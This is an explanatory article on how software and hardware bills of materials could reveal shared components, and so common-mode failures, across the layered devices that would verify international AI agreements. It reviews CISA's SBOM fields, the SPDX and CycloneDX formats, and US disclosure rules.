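# Software and hardware bills of materials for finding shared dependencies in AI treaty verification devices

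## Component inventories and layered verification

A bill of materials is a list of everything that goes into a product. Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili (2026), in *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials*, trace such lists from engineering drawings for weapons in the First World War to the database that IBM designed in the 1960s to track millions of parts for the Apollo spacecraft. A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components and how they depend on one another. A *hardware bill of materials* (HBOM) lists a device's physical parts, with their makers and places of origin. Companies and governments use both mainly to find out whether something they own contains a faulty or untrusted part.

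The same lists might help verify arms control agreements on artificial intelligence. If rival states ever agree to limit AI development, each will want to check that the others comply. Some proposals call for several separate kinds of checks, so that inspectors can still monitor compliance if one device fails. This only works if the devices do not all fail for the same reason, and an inventory of their parts is one way to look for such a reason in advance.

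### The parts of one device

A typical verification device, invented here as an example, is a small box that inspectors attach to a cable between AI chips in a data centre. The box copies passing traffic, computes short fingerprints of it, and signs the fingerprints so that any later change can be detected. Its circuit board holds a processor and a network chip. A memory chip beside the processor holds the *firmware*, the software that starts the device and runs its hardware. An operating system, perhaps a cut-down Linux, runs above the firmware, and a logging program runs on top of that. The logging program gets its code for fingerprints and signatures from a cryptographic library, a ready-made collection of such code that many other products also use.

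Each of these items is a *component*, meaning any separately identifiable library, program, firmware image, chip or part that an inventory names. Firmware belongs in the software inventory because *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the current guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners abroad, counts it as a component along with ordinary programs.

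Under CISA's definition, a dependency exists when "one component is necessary for the operation of the other". The logging program needs the cryptographic library, so the library is a *direct dependency* of the program. The cryptographic library may in turn need a library for arithmetic on very large numbers. The arithmetic library is then a *transitive dependency* of the logging program, and the engineers who wrote the program may never have heard of it. Unpleasant surprises tend to come from transitive dependencies. Log4Shell, a security flaw that became public in December 2021, was in a logging component that was a hidden dependency of more than 10 million software projects, according to Zhang and colleagues. Otherwise unrelated cloud services, shop software and hospital systems became vulnerable on the same day.

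A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The box hashes network traffic, but hashes also belong in the inventory, where CISA asks for one for each software component. If two devices list a cryptographic library with the same hash, they run the same file, byte for byte. But two copies of one library compiled with slightly different settings have different hashes and can still share every flaw in the original code.

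The *supplier* of a component is the firm that provides it. The 2021 edition of the US guidance called for a "supplier name", but CISA replaced this in 2026 with "component producer", the entity that creates and defines the component, because people could not agree whether a distributor counted as a supplier. Both producers and distributors matter in a search for shared weaknesses, because two devices from different distributors may contain the same chip, and chips from different designers may pass through one warehouse where someone could tamper with them.

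Hardware components can contain other components. CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023), a voluntary scheme for vendors to tell purchasers what their products contain, gives the example of a finished product made of single components, a kit and an assembly that contains another assembly. A list that stops at the kit or assembly may leave out important information about its contents. If the builder of a verification device buys its network chip on a ready-made card, the HBOM might list the card but not the chip, its firmware or its designer.

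### Six layers of checking

The box comes from a larger scheme in a July 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how states might check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, defined as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. The *Prover*, which can be a company or a government, shows its compliance, and the *Verifier* checks it. The difficult case is a government acting together with the chip designers, manufacturers and cloud firms on its territory, because the Verifier can then trust none of them.

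The Verifier must establish four things: that the Prover has described its declared AI work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that the Prover has run no large undeclared work in data centres the Verifier knows about, and that the Prover owns no hidden data centres. In this scheme, a *verification layer* is a set of similar mechanisms that together cover all four, so a complete layer could verify compliance on its own. Baker and colleagues identify six such layers and call them "largely independent".

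| Layer | How it would work | Weakness that Baker and colleagues name | What an SBOM or HBOM could list |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | AI chips keep signed records of the work they run | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing | Security circuits, firmware and system software of the AI servers |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips | Chips, firmware, operating system and libraries of the taps and analysis computers |
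| Analog sensors | Sensors record power use and similar signals; secured computers re-run samples of declared work | Limited precision; unsolved technical problems | Parts and software of the sensors and analysis computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices | Nothing of substance |
| Interviews of personnel | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie | Nothing of substance |
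| National intelligence | Agencies collect human, signals and cyber intelligence | Adversarial; hard for third parties to confirm | Nothing of substance |

There are six layers, even though one complete layer would do, partly because no single layer looks strong enough. On-chip features offer the clearest view of what a chip computes, but they depend on hardware that the Prover's own side may have designed, and their security record is mixed. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's equivalents of the features this layer would use. Taps and sensors don't rely on the Prover's chips, but they can observe them only from outside, with less precision. Programmes that rely on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would hold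 up against a determined state.

Layering also matters because a Prover who wants to hide a violation needs to defeat only one of the Verifier's four checks and will pick the weakest. The regime is therefore about as good as its worst-covered check, and a second layer backs up that check with another mechanism. Layers can also make each other harder to beat. For example, to get around the on-chip features, a state might need people to find a hardware flaw, tamper with chips or swap a compromised design into a production line, and any of them could talk to an inspector or a foreign intelligence service.

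The scheme is still a plan, and the paper proposing it says that "many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested". It predicts that a capable state could circumvent the on-chip and off-chip layers until much more research and engineering is done. Eight months earlier, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had similarly judged that the vast majority of the approaches it surveyed needed years of development. Engineers have since worked out some of the devices in more detail. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) builds on the network-tap idea but moves the tap from individual servers to the link between a whole cluster and the outside world. The early stage of this work is mostly an advantage for finding shared dependencies, because designers can still change the parts.

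### Why shared parts undo redundancy

A *common-mode failure* occurs when one cause makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. Suppose the tap and a power meter in the same data centre sign their readings with the same cryptographic library, and the Prover's intelligence service finds a flaw in the library that lets it forge signatures. The Prover can then run a forbidden training job and send the Verifier forged traffic records and power readings that agree with each other and appear to come from the tap and the meter. The Verifier will probably treat the agreement as confirmation. This is worse than losing both layers, because the false power readings make the false traffic records more believable. Multiplying the layers' small chances of failure together also gives the wrong result, because it assumes that the layers fail independently.

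Shared parts also make attacks easier to prepare. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that a state can secretly rehearse attacks on replicas of the equipment. Cankaya finds it somewhat reassuring that, to stay hidden, a cheater would have to get through every layer of defence at once, on every attempt. This is less reassuring if one rehearsed exploit can defeat several layers.

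The six layers are "largely independent" in method, but not necessarily in parts. Baker and colleagues group mechanisms with similar assumptions and trade-offs into a layer, and the layers differ in how they gather evidence. A power meter and a network tap, for example, observe different things, so fooling one is a different task from fooling the other. But the definition of a layer still allows the meter and the tap to run the same operating system on the same model of processor.

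Several features of the proposal make that sort of overlap fairly likely. It says that the technical mechanisms face common security problems "which may be amenable to shared solutions", and a shared solution will often be a shared component. One security expert interviewed by the RAND team thought that KVM, an open-source hypervisor (software that keeps several operating systems on one machine apart), would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. Once somebody has paid for that audit, it would be odd to audit a different hypervisor for every layer. The Verifier also needs secure computers to analyse what it collects. The proposal discusses a "trusted cluster" of such computers for the taps and for the sensors, and as an option for the on-chip records. A regime short of money might well build a single cluster and run all three layers' analysis on it. Haste would also make overlap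 more likely. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for suitable existing taps and sensors before designing new ones, and Cankaya wants equipment that inspectors could deploy within weeks or months, in principle from off-the-shelf components. Such equipment tends to use a limited number of popular chips and libraries.

A single component that many experts have studied may be safer than three that few have examined, and the RAND paper recommends that all parties to an agreement use the same simple, open, mutually vetted device designs. This advice concerns using one tap design in every country, which does not by itself put the same part into two layers. But a flaw that vetting misses will be present everywhere the component is used. The paper also notes that a Verifier could run the same computation on machines from different suppliers and compare the results, which would expose a backdoor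 in one of them unless the suppliers had coordinated. Deciding between a well-studied shared part and a variety of parts requires knowing which parts the layers share.

Component inventories might show the parties to a treaty what the on-chip features, network taps and analog sensors have in common, but only if the inventories are nearly complete and match the actual devices. Different makers would also have to describe components consistently enough for someone to match them across inventories, and states that distrust each other would have to be willing to compare the inventories.

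Even a perfect set of component inventories would cover only three of the six layers. The other three, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work, may use computers, but their success depends on what people know and whether they reveal it. These layers can also share causes of failure that a list of libraries and chips would not reveal. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator might confine its scheme to a small group of well-vetted and closely watched staff, which would deprive all three layers of sources. They add that automation could reduce the number of people that AI development needs.

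### Proposals that come close

A limited search of the AI verification literature found no proposal to compile SBOMs or HBOMs for verification devices. The search did not cover writing on nuclear inspection equipment, where a precedent may exist. Several works discuss related ideas.

Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* includes "no single chain of trust" among its requirements: each network tap should ideally consist of several minimal devices from different supply chains, which compute the same hashes and check one another's results. Taps warrant this effort because they are, in Cankaya's words, "a critical point of failure" for both parties. An HBOM is the natural document for testing whether a design meets this requirement, since two devices with different brand names can contain a chip from the same designer. An SBOM would be much less useful here because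 these taps, unlike the box described above, run no software.

Baker and colleagues want states to disclose the designs of verification hardware and software, confirm that the disclosed designs are authentic, and test them for vulnerabilities. This demands more than an inventory, but it examines each design for its own flaws and does not compare the designs with one another. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a hypothetical treaty under which states declare the location, specifications and unique identifiers of their advanced AI chips. That declaration would list the chips under inspection but not the components of the inspectors' equipment. Bills of materials for AI systems, which *TAIBOM* (2025) discusses, also cover what is being inspected and not the equipment used to inspect it.

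Using component inventories to find what verification layers share is therefore an inference from practice elsewhere. The data needed would be much the same, but the search would start from a different place. Today an organisation usually starts with a newly discovered flaw and searches its SBOMs for products that contain the affected component. A treaty body would start with a set of devices and look for components that recur, before anyone knows of a flaw in them. CISA lists a similar use for HBOMs, judging how diversified a product's supply chain is, though the concern there is shortages. The larger difference is in the incentives of whoever writes the inventory. A vendor that gives a customer a careless inventory risks losing the customer's business, whereas a state that intends to cheat has a strong reason to leave out the component it knows how to break.

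## What an inventory must record

Nobody can match a component across two inventories unless both makers recorded the same kinds of facts about it. The voluntary guidance that CISA published with 17 partner agencies on 29 July 2026 is the closest thing to a common template. It replaces a 2021 edition from another US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, and raises the number of data fields from seven to 17. The partners include agencies from Europe, India, Japan and South Korea, but none from China or Russia, so a treaty with either country would need separate agreement on a template.

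### The 17 fields

Nine fields describe the inventory itself, and eight describe each component in it. In the table, "build" means turning source code into a program that a device can run.

| Describes | Field | In the 2021 edition? | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Author | Yes | Who compiled the list |
| Inventory | Author signature | No | Whether the list came from that author, unaltered |
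| Inventory | Generation context | No | Whether the data come from before, during or after the build |
| Inventory | Timestamp | Yes | When the author last changed the list |
| Inventory | Inventory version | No | Whether this is the first list or a revision |
| Inventory | Tool name | No | Which program produced the list |
| Inventory | Tool version | No | Which release of that program |
| Inventory | Format name | No | How to read the file |
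| Inventory | Format version | No | Which edition of the format applies |
| Component | Producer | Yes, as "supplier name" | Who created the component |
| Component | Name | Yes | What the producer calls it |
| Component | Version | Yes | Which release it is |
| Component | Identifiers | Yes | Whether two entries refer to the same component |
| Component | Hash value | No | Whether two entries refer to the same file |
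| Component | Hash algorithm | No | Whether two hash values are comparable |
| Component | Dependency relationship | Yes | Which other components need it |
| Component | Licence | No | On what legal terms people may use it |

The producer field distinguishes components that share a name. CISA wants exactly one organisation in it, and if nobody can tell who produced an open-source component, the inventory's author should mark its provenance as unknown. Names are still a poor basis for matching, because one maker may write "OpenSSL" where another writes "OpenSSL Project". A *component identifier* is a standard name that software can match across inventories. The Package-URL, for example, combines the kind of package with its name and version. Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) is the naming scheme of the main US database of software flaws. People assign both of these and can make mistakes. Other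 identifiers, such as OmniBOR and the Software Hash Identifier, are computed from the component's contents. CISA asks for at least one identifier, and for all of them where a component has several. More identifiers are better for a treaty body, because two makers who each pick only one may pick different schemes.

If the tap has release 5.2 of a library and the meter has release 5.1, the two copies probably share most of their code and many of their undiscovered flaws. A search that counted only exact matches would miss this. The same file also gives unrelated hashes under different algorithms. CISA lets authors choose any approved algorithm, but parties to a treaty would do better to agree on one.

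The dependency relationship shows how the listed components connect. It also covers copied code. Engineers sometimes copy a few hundred lines from another project into their own program, which then has the original's flaws but no separate library to list. CISA regards copied code as a dependency in effect, and suggests listing it as if it were a local variant of the original project. CISA doesn't require this, but a treaty probably should, because people tend to copy small cryptographic routines.

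An inventory must record its generation context, which includes whether it was made before or after the build. A list made from source code before the build contains the components the engineers asked for, while a list made by analysing the finished program contains the components the analyst could recognise. If the tap's inventory is of one kind and the meter's is of the other, some of the differences between them will come from the method and not from the devices. The rules should therefore require lists from the same stage for every device or, better, one list from each stage.

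An inventory's author is whoever ran the tool that made it, who may not be the software's producer. One tap could therefore have two inventories, one by its maker and one by the Verifier. The signature ties each list to its author and exposes later changes. A signed list can still be false, but a Prover who signs a false one will struggle to disown it. CISA's minimum does not cover the accuracy or completeness of the contents. For readers who want to check them, CISA suggests public software repositories and analysis of the finished program.

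### Depth and gaps

The 2021 edition called for only top-level (direct) dependencies, a limit CISA attributes to the tools of the time. An inventory of the tap's logging program could therefore list its cryptographic library but not the libraries that library depends on. Suppose the power meter uses a different cryptographic library, but both depend on the same arithmetic library. Inventories made to the 2021 standard would show no overlap, even though an error in the arithmetic library could break the signatures of both devices.

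CISA now asks for "all components that make up the target software, including transitive dependencies". It also says there is no minimum depth, which probably means that no fixed number of levels counts as enough. CISA wants a recipient to be able to conclude, from a component's absence, that a new flaw in that component does not affect the software, and that conclusion would be unsafe if an inventory could stop at any level. A reluctant maker might still read "no minimum depth" as permission to stop early, so a treaty should explicitly require every level. The search for shared components also relies on absence, because two layers appear separate only if neither list contains the other's parts.

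CISA lets an author link to separate inventories for individual components instead of putting everything in one file, provided that the recipient can open them all. This condition could be a serious obstacle for a treaty body, since a chip vendor in a third country might show its inventory to the device maker but not to foreign inspectors. If a program contains several copies of a component whose details differ, each copy gets its own entry. A tap might have an old copy of a library in its firmware and a newer one in its logging program, and updating the newer copy would leave the old one unchanged.

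Every new version of the software needs a new inventory, and so does every correction of an error. An inventory may leave out files that contain no code, but it may include configuration files that matter for security. A tap's list of trusted certificates would be worth including, because two devices that share no code can still trust the same outside authority.

Most inventories will have gaps, and CISA asks the author to mark each as unknown or withheld. The 2021 edition had a single category of "known unknowns", which organisations found ambiguous. The distinction is more useful between rival states than between a vendor and its customer. If the tap's maker doesn't know who wrote the firmware in the network chip, both parties can try to find out by asking the chip vendor or examining the firmware. If the maker knows but won't disclose it, the parties can negotiate access, for example by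 letting inspectors read the entry in a secure room. CISA expects authors to have a process for handling questions about redacted information. Recipients may regard an inventory as incomplete if its author withholds essential data.

A dishonest author can write "unknown" instead of "withheld", or leave a component out so that there is no gap to ask about. The labels mainly help with authors who are secretive but don't lie.

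### SPDX and CycloneDX

CISA specifies what an inventory should contain but doesn't prescribe a file format. It points to two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, and asks organisations to accept any format that is widely used and works with the others. SPDX and CycloneDX can both record the basic facts about a library, but they differ more in how they handle relationships and hardware.

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and Ecma International has published it as a formal standard, *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). The current version is 1.7. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* puts software and hardware in one list of components and labels each entry by type, such as library, firmware or physical device. The format records containment and dependency separately. An entry can contain other entries, as a network card contains a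 chip, and a different section of the file lists which components need which others to work. A dependency map must use both records, because a fault in the chip will affect the card even if the file lists no dependency between them.

CycloneDX 1.7 also lets an author mark a component as external, meaning that the surrounding system provides it. For example, the logging program might use the operating system's cryptographic library. The author may then give a range of acceptable versions instead of one. A range is reasonable for software that will run on many computers but too vague for a sealed verification device, so the operating system's own inventory would have to supply the exact version.

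Authors can state how complete each part of the record is. CycloneDX's *Component Assembly Compositions* gives the example of an application that includes a partner's library, which in turn contains an open-source library. The author marks the contents of the partner's library as complete. According to MetaCPAN's *SBOM::CycloneDX::Enum::AggregateType*, the manual page of a programming tool for CycloneDX, "complete" means only that no further relationships "are known to exist", so an author who has barely looked for them could truthfully use the label.

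SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is a Linux Foundation project. An SPDX 3 file is a graph with one entry for each component and one typed entry for each relationship between two components. The type can show that one component contains another, depends on it, or was used as a tool to build it. This suits dependency mapping well, though whoever merges the inventories must decide which types count as a shared weakness. SPDX's *Specifications* page lists 3.0 as the current version, but the international standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, still corresponds to the older version 2.2.1.

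SPDX groups its fields into profiles, and version 3.0 has no profile for hardware. It can label software as firmware but cannot properly describe the chip that runs it. Version 3.1 is meant to fix this with a hardware profile that links silicon, board, firmware, operating system and application, and it increases the number of relationship types from 59 to 76 (Bennet, 2026, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*). The project released a first candidate for testing in January 2026 and warned that features might still change or be removed. SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) had reported no final version by mid-October, and a tool for embedded firmware that it listed that month still produced output in version 3.0.1.

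SPDX was also behind on two of CISA's newer requests. In November 2025 its technical team still had proposals on its agenda to mark data as unknown or redacted and to add digital signatures to the format. CycloneDX has a signature field for the whole file and for each component, but its completeness labels do not distinguish unknown data from redacted data either.

CycloneDX would be the easier choice for a verification device started today, because one file can cover both the chips and the code. Its hardware entries are fairly thin, however. They give the address of the manufacturing company but not the location of the factory that made the part. The project has promised more detail in version 2.0, including the region where each step from mining to assembly took place and who carried it out. It expected to release that version in autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval in December.

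In practice, a treaty body would receive inventories in a mixture of formats and versions. For example, wolfSSL, a cryptographic library for embedded devices, can now generate its own inventory. As of November 2026, it produced one file in CycloneDX 1.6 and two in SPDX 2.3 (Ishikiriyama, 2026, *wolfSSL 5.9.4 Introduces Automated SBOM Generation for CRA Compliance*), although newer versions of both formats already existed.

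### A record for one library

The following invented record, in CycloneDX 1.7, covers a tap's logging program, the cryptographic library the program depends on, and the arithmetic library that the cryptographic library depends on. The cryptographic library's entry has much the same fields as wolfSSL's files. The hash is shortened.

```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
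  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "lifecycles": [ { "phase": "build" } ],
    "manufacturer": { "name": "Example Taps Ltd" },
    "component": { "bom-ref": "logger", "type": "application",
                   "name": "tap-logger", "version": "2.3.0" }
  },
  "components": [
    { "bom-ref": "crypto", "type": "library",
      "manufacturer": { "name": "Example Crypto Project" },
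      "name": "examplecrypt", "version": "5.2.0",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7d1e...c904" } ],
      "purl": "pkg:generic/examplecrypt@5.2.0" },
    { "bom-ref": "bignum", "type": "library",
      "name": "examplenum", "version": "1.8.1" }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "logger", "dependsOn": [ "crypto" ] },
    { "ref": "crypto", "dependsOn": [ "bignum" ] }
  ],
  "compositions": [
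    { "aggregate": "incomplete", "dependencies": [ "bignum" ] }
  ]
}
```

The first two lines give the format and its version. The `version` on the next line is that of the inventory, not the software, and 1 means the first edition. Inside `metadata`, the timestamp dates the inventory, and `lifecycles` records what CISA calls the generation context. Here the data come from the build, when exact versions are usually available. The `manufacturer` line is easy to misread because here it names the organisation that created the inventory, which CISA calls the author. The `component` line names the logging program as the subject of the inventory.

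The `components` section describes the two libraries. Each entry's `bom-ref` is an identifier that other lines use to refer to it. In the cryptographic library's entry, `manufacturer` means the producer of the component. The entry then lists the library's name, version, hash with its algorithm, and Package-URL (`purl`). A treaty body could search the power meter's inventory for that Package-URL or hash.

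An inventory might list an arithmetic library with only a name and a version. The CycloneDX format accepts this entry because it requires little more than a type and a name for each component. CISA would also want a producer, an identifier and a hash, or a note that they are unknown or withheld. A file can therefore pass an automatic format check and still be nearly useless for matching components across devices.

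The `dependencies` lines show that the logging program depends on the cryptographic library, which depends on the arithmetic library. Without the second line, the arithmetic library would be listed but not connected to anything. The `compositions` line marks the arithmetic library's own dependencies as "incomplete", which means that it has further dependencies missing from the record. A reader cannot tell whether Example Taps failed to identify them or chose not to list them. Even the better-described library falls short of CISA's minimum, since the record lacks a signature, the name and version of the tool, and a licence.

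Real taps may not have a separate library file to hash. Ishikiriyama notes that many embedded products compile wolfSSL's source code straight into their firmware. For these products, wolfSSL's script computes one combined fingerprint from the source files that went into the build, and an auditor can recompute it from the public code. Two devices that used the same wolfSSL source files would have the same fingerprint even if their firmware looked entirely different. If one of them left out a few files, the fingerprints would differ, and an auditor would have to identify the shared library by its name and version. The inventory also lists the optional features that the maker switched on, which helps show whether a flaw in one feature could affect both devices.

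### Fields a treaty would add

CISA's minimum list omits some things that could make two verification layers fail together, because they are not components of the finished product. The additions below are inferences from the needs of a treaty body.

An inventory must record the build tools, above all the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor. A corrupted compiler could insert the same weakness into a tap and a power meter even if they share no libraries. CISA's definition of a dependency excludes the compiler because the finished software doesn't need it to run, and the "tool" in CISA's fields is the program that wrote the inventory. SPDX and CycloneDX can both record this information, however. The SPDX build profile has fields for the set of build tools, the configuration and its hash, the settings, and the start and end times. CycloneDX has a section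 called `formulation` for the steps that produced a component.

The inventory should also list signing keys. Devices often accept new firmware only if it has a valid signature from the maker's private key. If one company signs the firmware of both the tap and the meter with the same key, anyone who steals that key can replace the firmware on both. For each key, the inventory should give a fingerprint of the matching public key, which is safe to disclose, and name whoever controls the private key. It should record the same details for the keys that devices use to sign their readings.

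The list should also state who may issue updates and whether installing them requires both parties' consent. Two devices with no common parts at inspection could gain one through a later update. CISA's rule that each update needs a new inventory helps only if someone reads that inventory before the update is installed. CycloneDX 1.7 has no obvious place to record who controls updates or who holds the key, but it lets authors add their own named values, so the parties would only have to agree on the names.

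Each inventory would have to list the serial numbers of the physical devices it covers and state which verification layer they serve. An ordinary software bill of materials describes a release of a program, which may run on thousands of machines. A treaty body needs to know, for example, that the release runs on the network tap in a particular data centre, and that this tap belongs to a different layer from the power meter beside it.

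Finally, the parties would want to record who supplied each fact. The Prover might report one producer for a chip, and the Verifier's laboratory might find another. CycloneDX 1.7 can already record who provided individual fields. Version 2.0 should let a supplier and an independent auditor put conflicting conclusions in one document, each with its own name and evidence. The entries on which the Prover and Verifier disagree would be the natural place for inspectors to start.

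## What governments already require suppliers to disclose

US and EU rules require some manufacturers to list their components, or to keep equivalent records that a regulator can demand. The rules give foreign inspectors no right to see these records, and the most detailed rule exists to keep out a rival state's components. But a treaty body could copy some of the clauses, and could get inventories more easily by asking suppliers for documents they have already written.

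### US federal purchasing since 2021

The US government first used its power as a customer to get suppliers to disclose more. In 2020, intruders reached federal agencies through a tampered software update from the firm SolarWinds. President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on improving cybersecurity in May 2021, and the order led to the 2021 edition of the minimum elements two months later.

In memorandum M-22-18, issued in September 2022, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to get software producers to sign a statement that they followed federal guidance on secure development. According to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, the memorandum applied to firmware and operating systems as well as ordinary programs. A companion memorandum, M-23-16, clarified that only the producer of the finished product had to sign. OMB and CISA released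 a standard form for the statement in March 2024. Crowell's *Software De-Simplified* describes the form as a response to SolarWinds and smaller attacks.

Neither memorandum required SBOMs. M-22-18 left each agency to decide whether to ask for them. The signed statement described a firm's practices rather than its product's contents, so it would not have helped find shared components. The makers of a network tap and a power meter could both have signed it truthfully while using the same cryptographic library.

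OMB cancelled both memoranda on 23 January 2026 with a third, M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. OMB's director, Vought (2026), wrote that the old policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He added that it had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had neglected the threat from insecure hardware.

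Under M-26-05, agencies must still maintain a complete inventory of their software and hardware. This probably means a list of products, not their components, since SBOMs appear separately as an option. An agency may require a software producer by contract to provide a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, the contract should specify an SBOM of the "runtime production environment", meaning the software running the live service. Agencies may also keep using the old form. For further guidance, Vought refers them to federal advice on secure development, the 2025 draft of CISA's minimum elements and CISA's HBOM framework. He suggests no contract term for HBOMs, which is a little odd given his complaint about hardware.

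The cloud clause would suit a treaty well, because an inventory of a test version of a shared analysis cluster could omit anything the operators added later. A treaty body could likewise ask for a list of what is running on each installed tap and meter, rather than what the maker had in the laboratory.

Some criticism of M-26-05 came from the industry it was meant to relieve. SAFECode, an association of software companies that promotes secure development, said it had not found the signed statement especially burdensome. Its main concern had been that the statement covered only some of the recommended practices. It also pointed out that one statement had been valid across the government, whereas separate agency rules could force vendors to prepare a different package for each customer. In *OMB Rolled Back the Rules. Security Did Not Get Easier*, Sonatype accepts the goal of ending "security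 theater" but argues that removing paperwork does not improve security by itself. Sonatype sells tools for tracking software components, so it has a commercial interest in the continuous, automated checks it recommends instead.

OMB has a point about paperwork, since a signature on a form is weak evidence of security. But SAFECode's worry about separate rules is more relevant to a treaty, because inventories would be harder to compare if the makers of taps and meters answered to different agencies with different templates. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* notes that suppliers can no longer rely on a single federal framework and that the practical effect is not yet clear.

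The July 2026 edition of the minimum elements for SBOMs did not restore a mandate. CISA writes that the elements "do not create new requirements" and only refine how organisations should produce and request SBOMs. They become binding when a contract or law refers to them. M-26-05 refers to the 2025 draft, so anyone who borrows the memo's wording should name the 2026 edition instead.

Agencies from 13 other countries co-authored that edition: Australia, Canada, Czechia, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland, Slovakia and South Korea. China, Russia and the United Kingdom did not take part, although the United Kingdom had joined the other G7 members in issuing guidance on SBOMs for AI systems two months earlier. Germany, India and Japan also have national SBOM guidance, and India's covers other types of bills of materials too. If the parties to a treaty bought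 devices from a neutral country such as India, manufacturers there might already know what an inventory should contain.

### Excluding a rival's components from cars

The US rule closest to a treaty body's problem covers connected vehicles. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted such vehicles and some of the hardware and software inside them, on the grounds that companies from China and Russia may have to share data from connected vehicles in the United States or allow remote access to them. The Trump administration has kept the rule.

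The current text, in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), covers two systems in passenger vehicles, the one that communicates by radio and the one that drives the car without a human. It bans Chinese and Russian software in both systems from model year 2027. Its hardware ban applies only to the communication system and starts with model year 2030, or in January 2029 for parts without a model year.

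A component falls under the ban if a Chinese or Russian firm designed, developed, manufactured or supplied it. A firm based anywhere can count as Chinese if a Chinese owner has the power to decide important matters for it, even if that owner holds only a minority stake and never uses the power. An engineer's nationality alone does not bring a component under the ban. The US Commerce Department explained its choices in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. It rejected a fixed ownership threshold because a firm could reduce the owner's stake on paper and leave the same people in control.

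Commerce also rejected car companies' request to allow small amounts of banned code. It replied that a supplier could get below any threshold by adding harmless code, and it saw no sensible way to measure the amount, whether in lines, libraries or commands. If one subcomponent of a self-driving program comes from a Chinese firm, the whole program therefore counts as Chinese. Similarly, a communication unit assembled in a third country is banned if the importer knows that it contains a Chinese microcontroller.

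This approach makes sense for a treaty too, since a few hundred lines of shared code can break the signatures of two devices. But the rule has large exemptions. The table below applies the rule's categories to the example tap, assuming a similar rule covered verification devices and treated the tap's network hardware like a car's radio hardware.

| Part of the tap | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
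| Newly written logging program | Yes | Proprietary application |
| Proprietary operating system | Yes | System software |
| Unmodified Linux | No | Open source |
| Unmodified open-source cryptographic library | No | Open source |
| The same library with private changes | Yes | The maker has changed the code and not shared it |
| Proprietary code from before 17 March 2026 | Usually not | Exempt unless a firm tied to a foreign adversary has since maintained or altered it |
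| Network chip | Yes | Programmable communication hardware |
| Firmware that controls the network chip | Not as software | The rule excludes firmware, although its definition of an HBOM includes it |
| Diodes and brackets | No | Passive or mechanical parts |

The exempt parts include many of the components most likely to be shared. Commerce left them out because it thought itself poorly placed to judge individual contributors to open-source projects, and it relied on public code to make tampering visible. It also accepted that tracing every past author of an old program would be a heavy burden. These reasons are adequate for keeping Chinese companies out of cars, but not for finding common causes of failure, because an honest mistake in a public library can defeat two layers just as well as a planted one. A treaty that copied the rule's definitions would miss the cryptographic library used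 in both the tap and the meter.

#### The evidence behind a declaration

Importers and manufacturers must send Commerce a Declaration of Conformity at least 60 days before the first import or sale in each model year. They certify that the hardware or software doesn't come from a banned source, that they have investigated their supply chain, and that they or a third party hold documents to support this. eCFR allows hardware to be documented "through an HBOM or otherwise" and has a matching phrase about SBOMs for software, so a company can comply without making a bill of materials.

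Commerce originally proposed that companies submit SBOMs and HBOMs with every declaration, along with a list of the outside computers that the communication hardware contacts. Companies objected that the requirements were vague and costly, and worried that hackers would steal a government collection of technical details from across the industry. Under the final rule, companies or their agents keep the records unless Commerce asks for them. The Federal Register presents this partly as a way to reduce the amount of sensitive information the government holds. A treaty body should expect stronger security objections, since it would hold a list of the parts that protect the treaty.

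Commerce also reduced the minimum content of the software records. It dropped the version, hash, Package-URL and unique identifier from its proposal after companies said that scanning tools might not provide so much detail. The records must still identify the author, timestamp, component name and supplier name for each proprietary addition. Two inventories that met only this minimum could be matched only by name, which is unreliable, and neither would have to list open-source libraries.

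Commerce considered requiring only records, without a declaration, but decided that this would not encourage companies to act early. If an importer found a banned part only after selling the cars, it would have to recall them, and recalls rarely reach every car. Someone with authority to certify for the company must sign the declaration, and false statements can lead to prosecution. Wilful violations of the rule carry a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both.

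The rule also covers deliberate ignorance. Under its definition, someone acts "knowingly" if they are aware of a high probability that a fact is true, and a court can infer this awareness from their deliberate avoidance of the facts. This definition would be worth copying, because a device maker could otherwise list the firmware in a network chip as "unknown" after deliberately not asking what it was.

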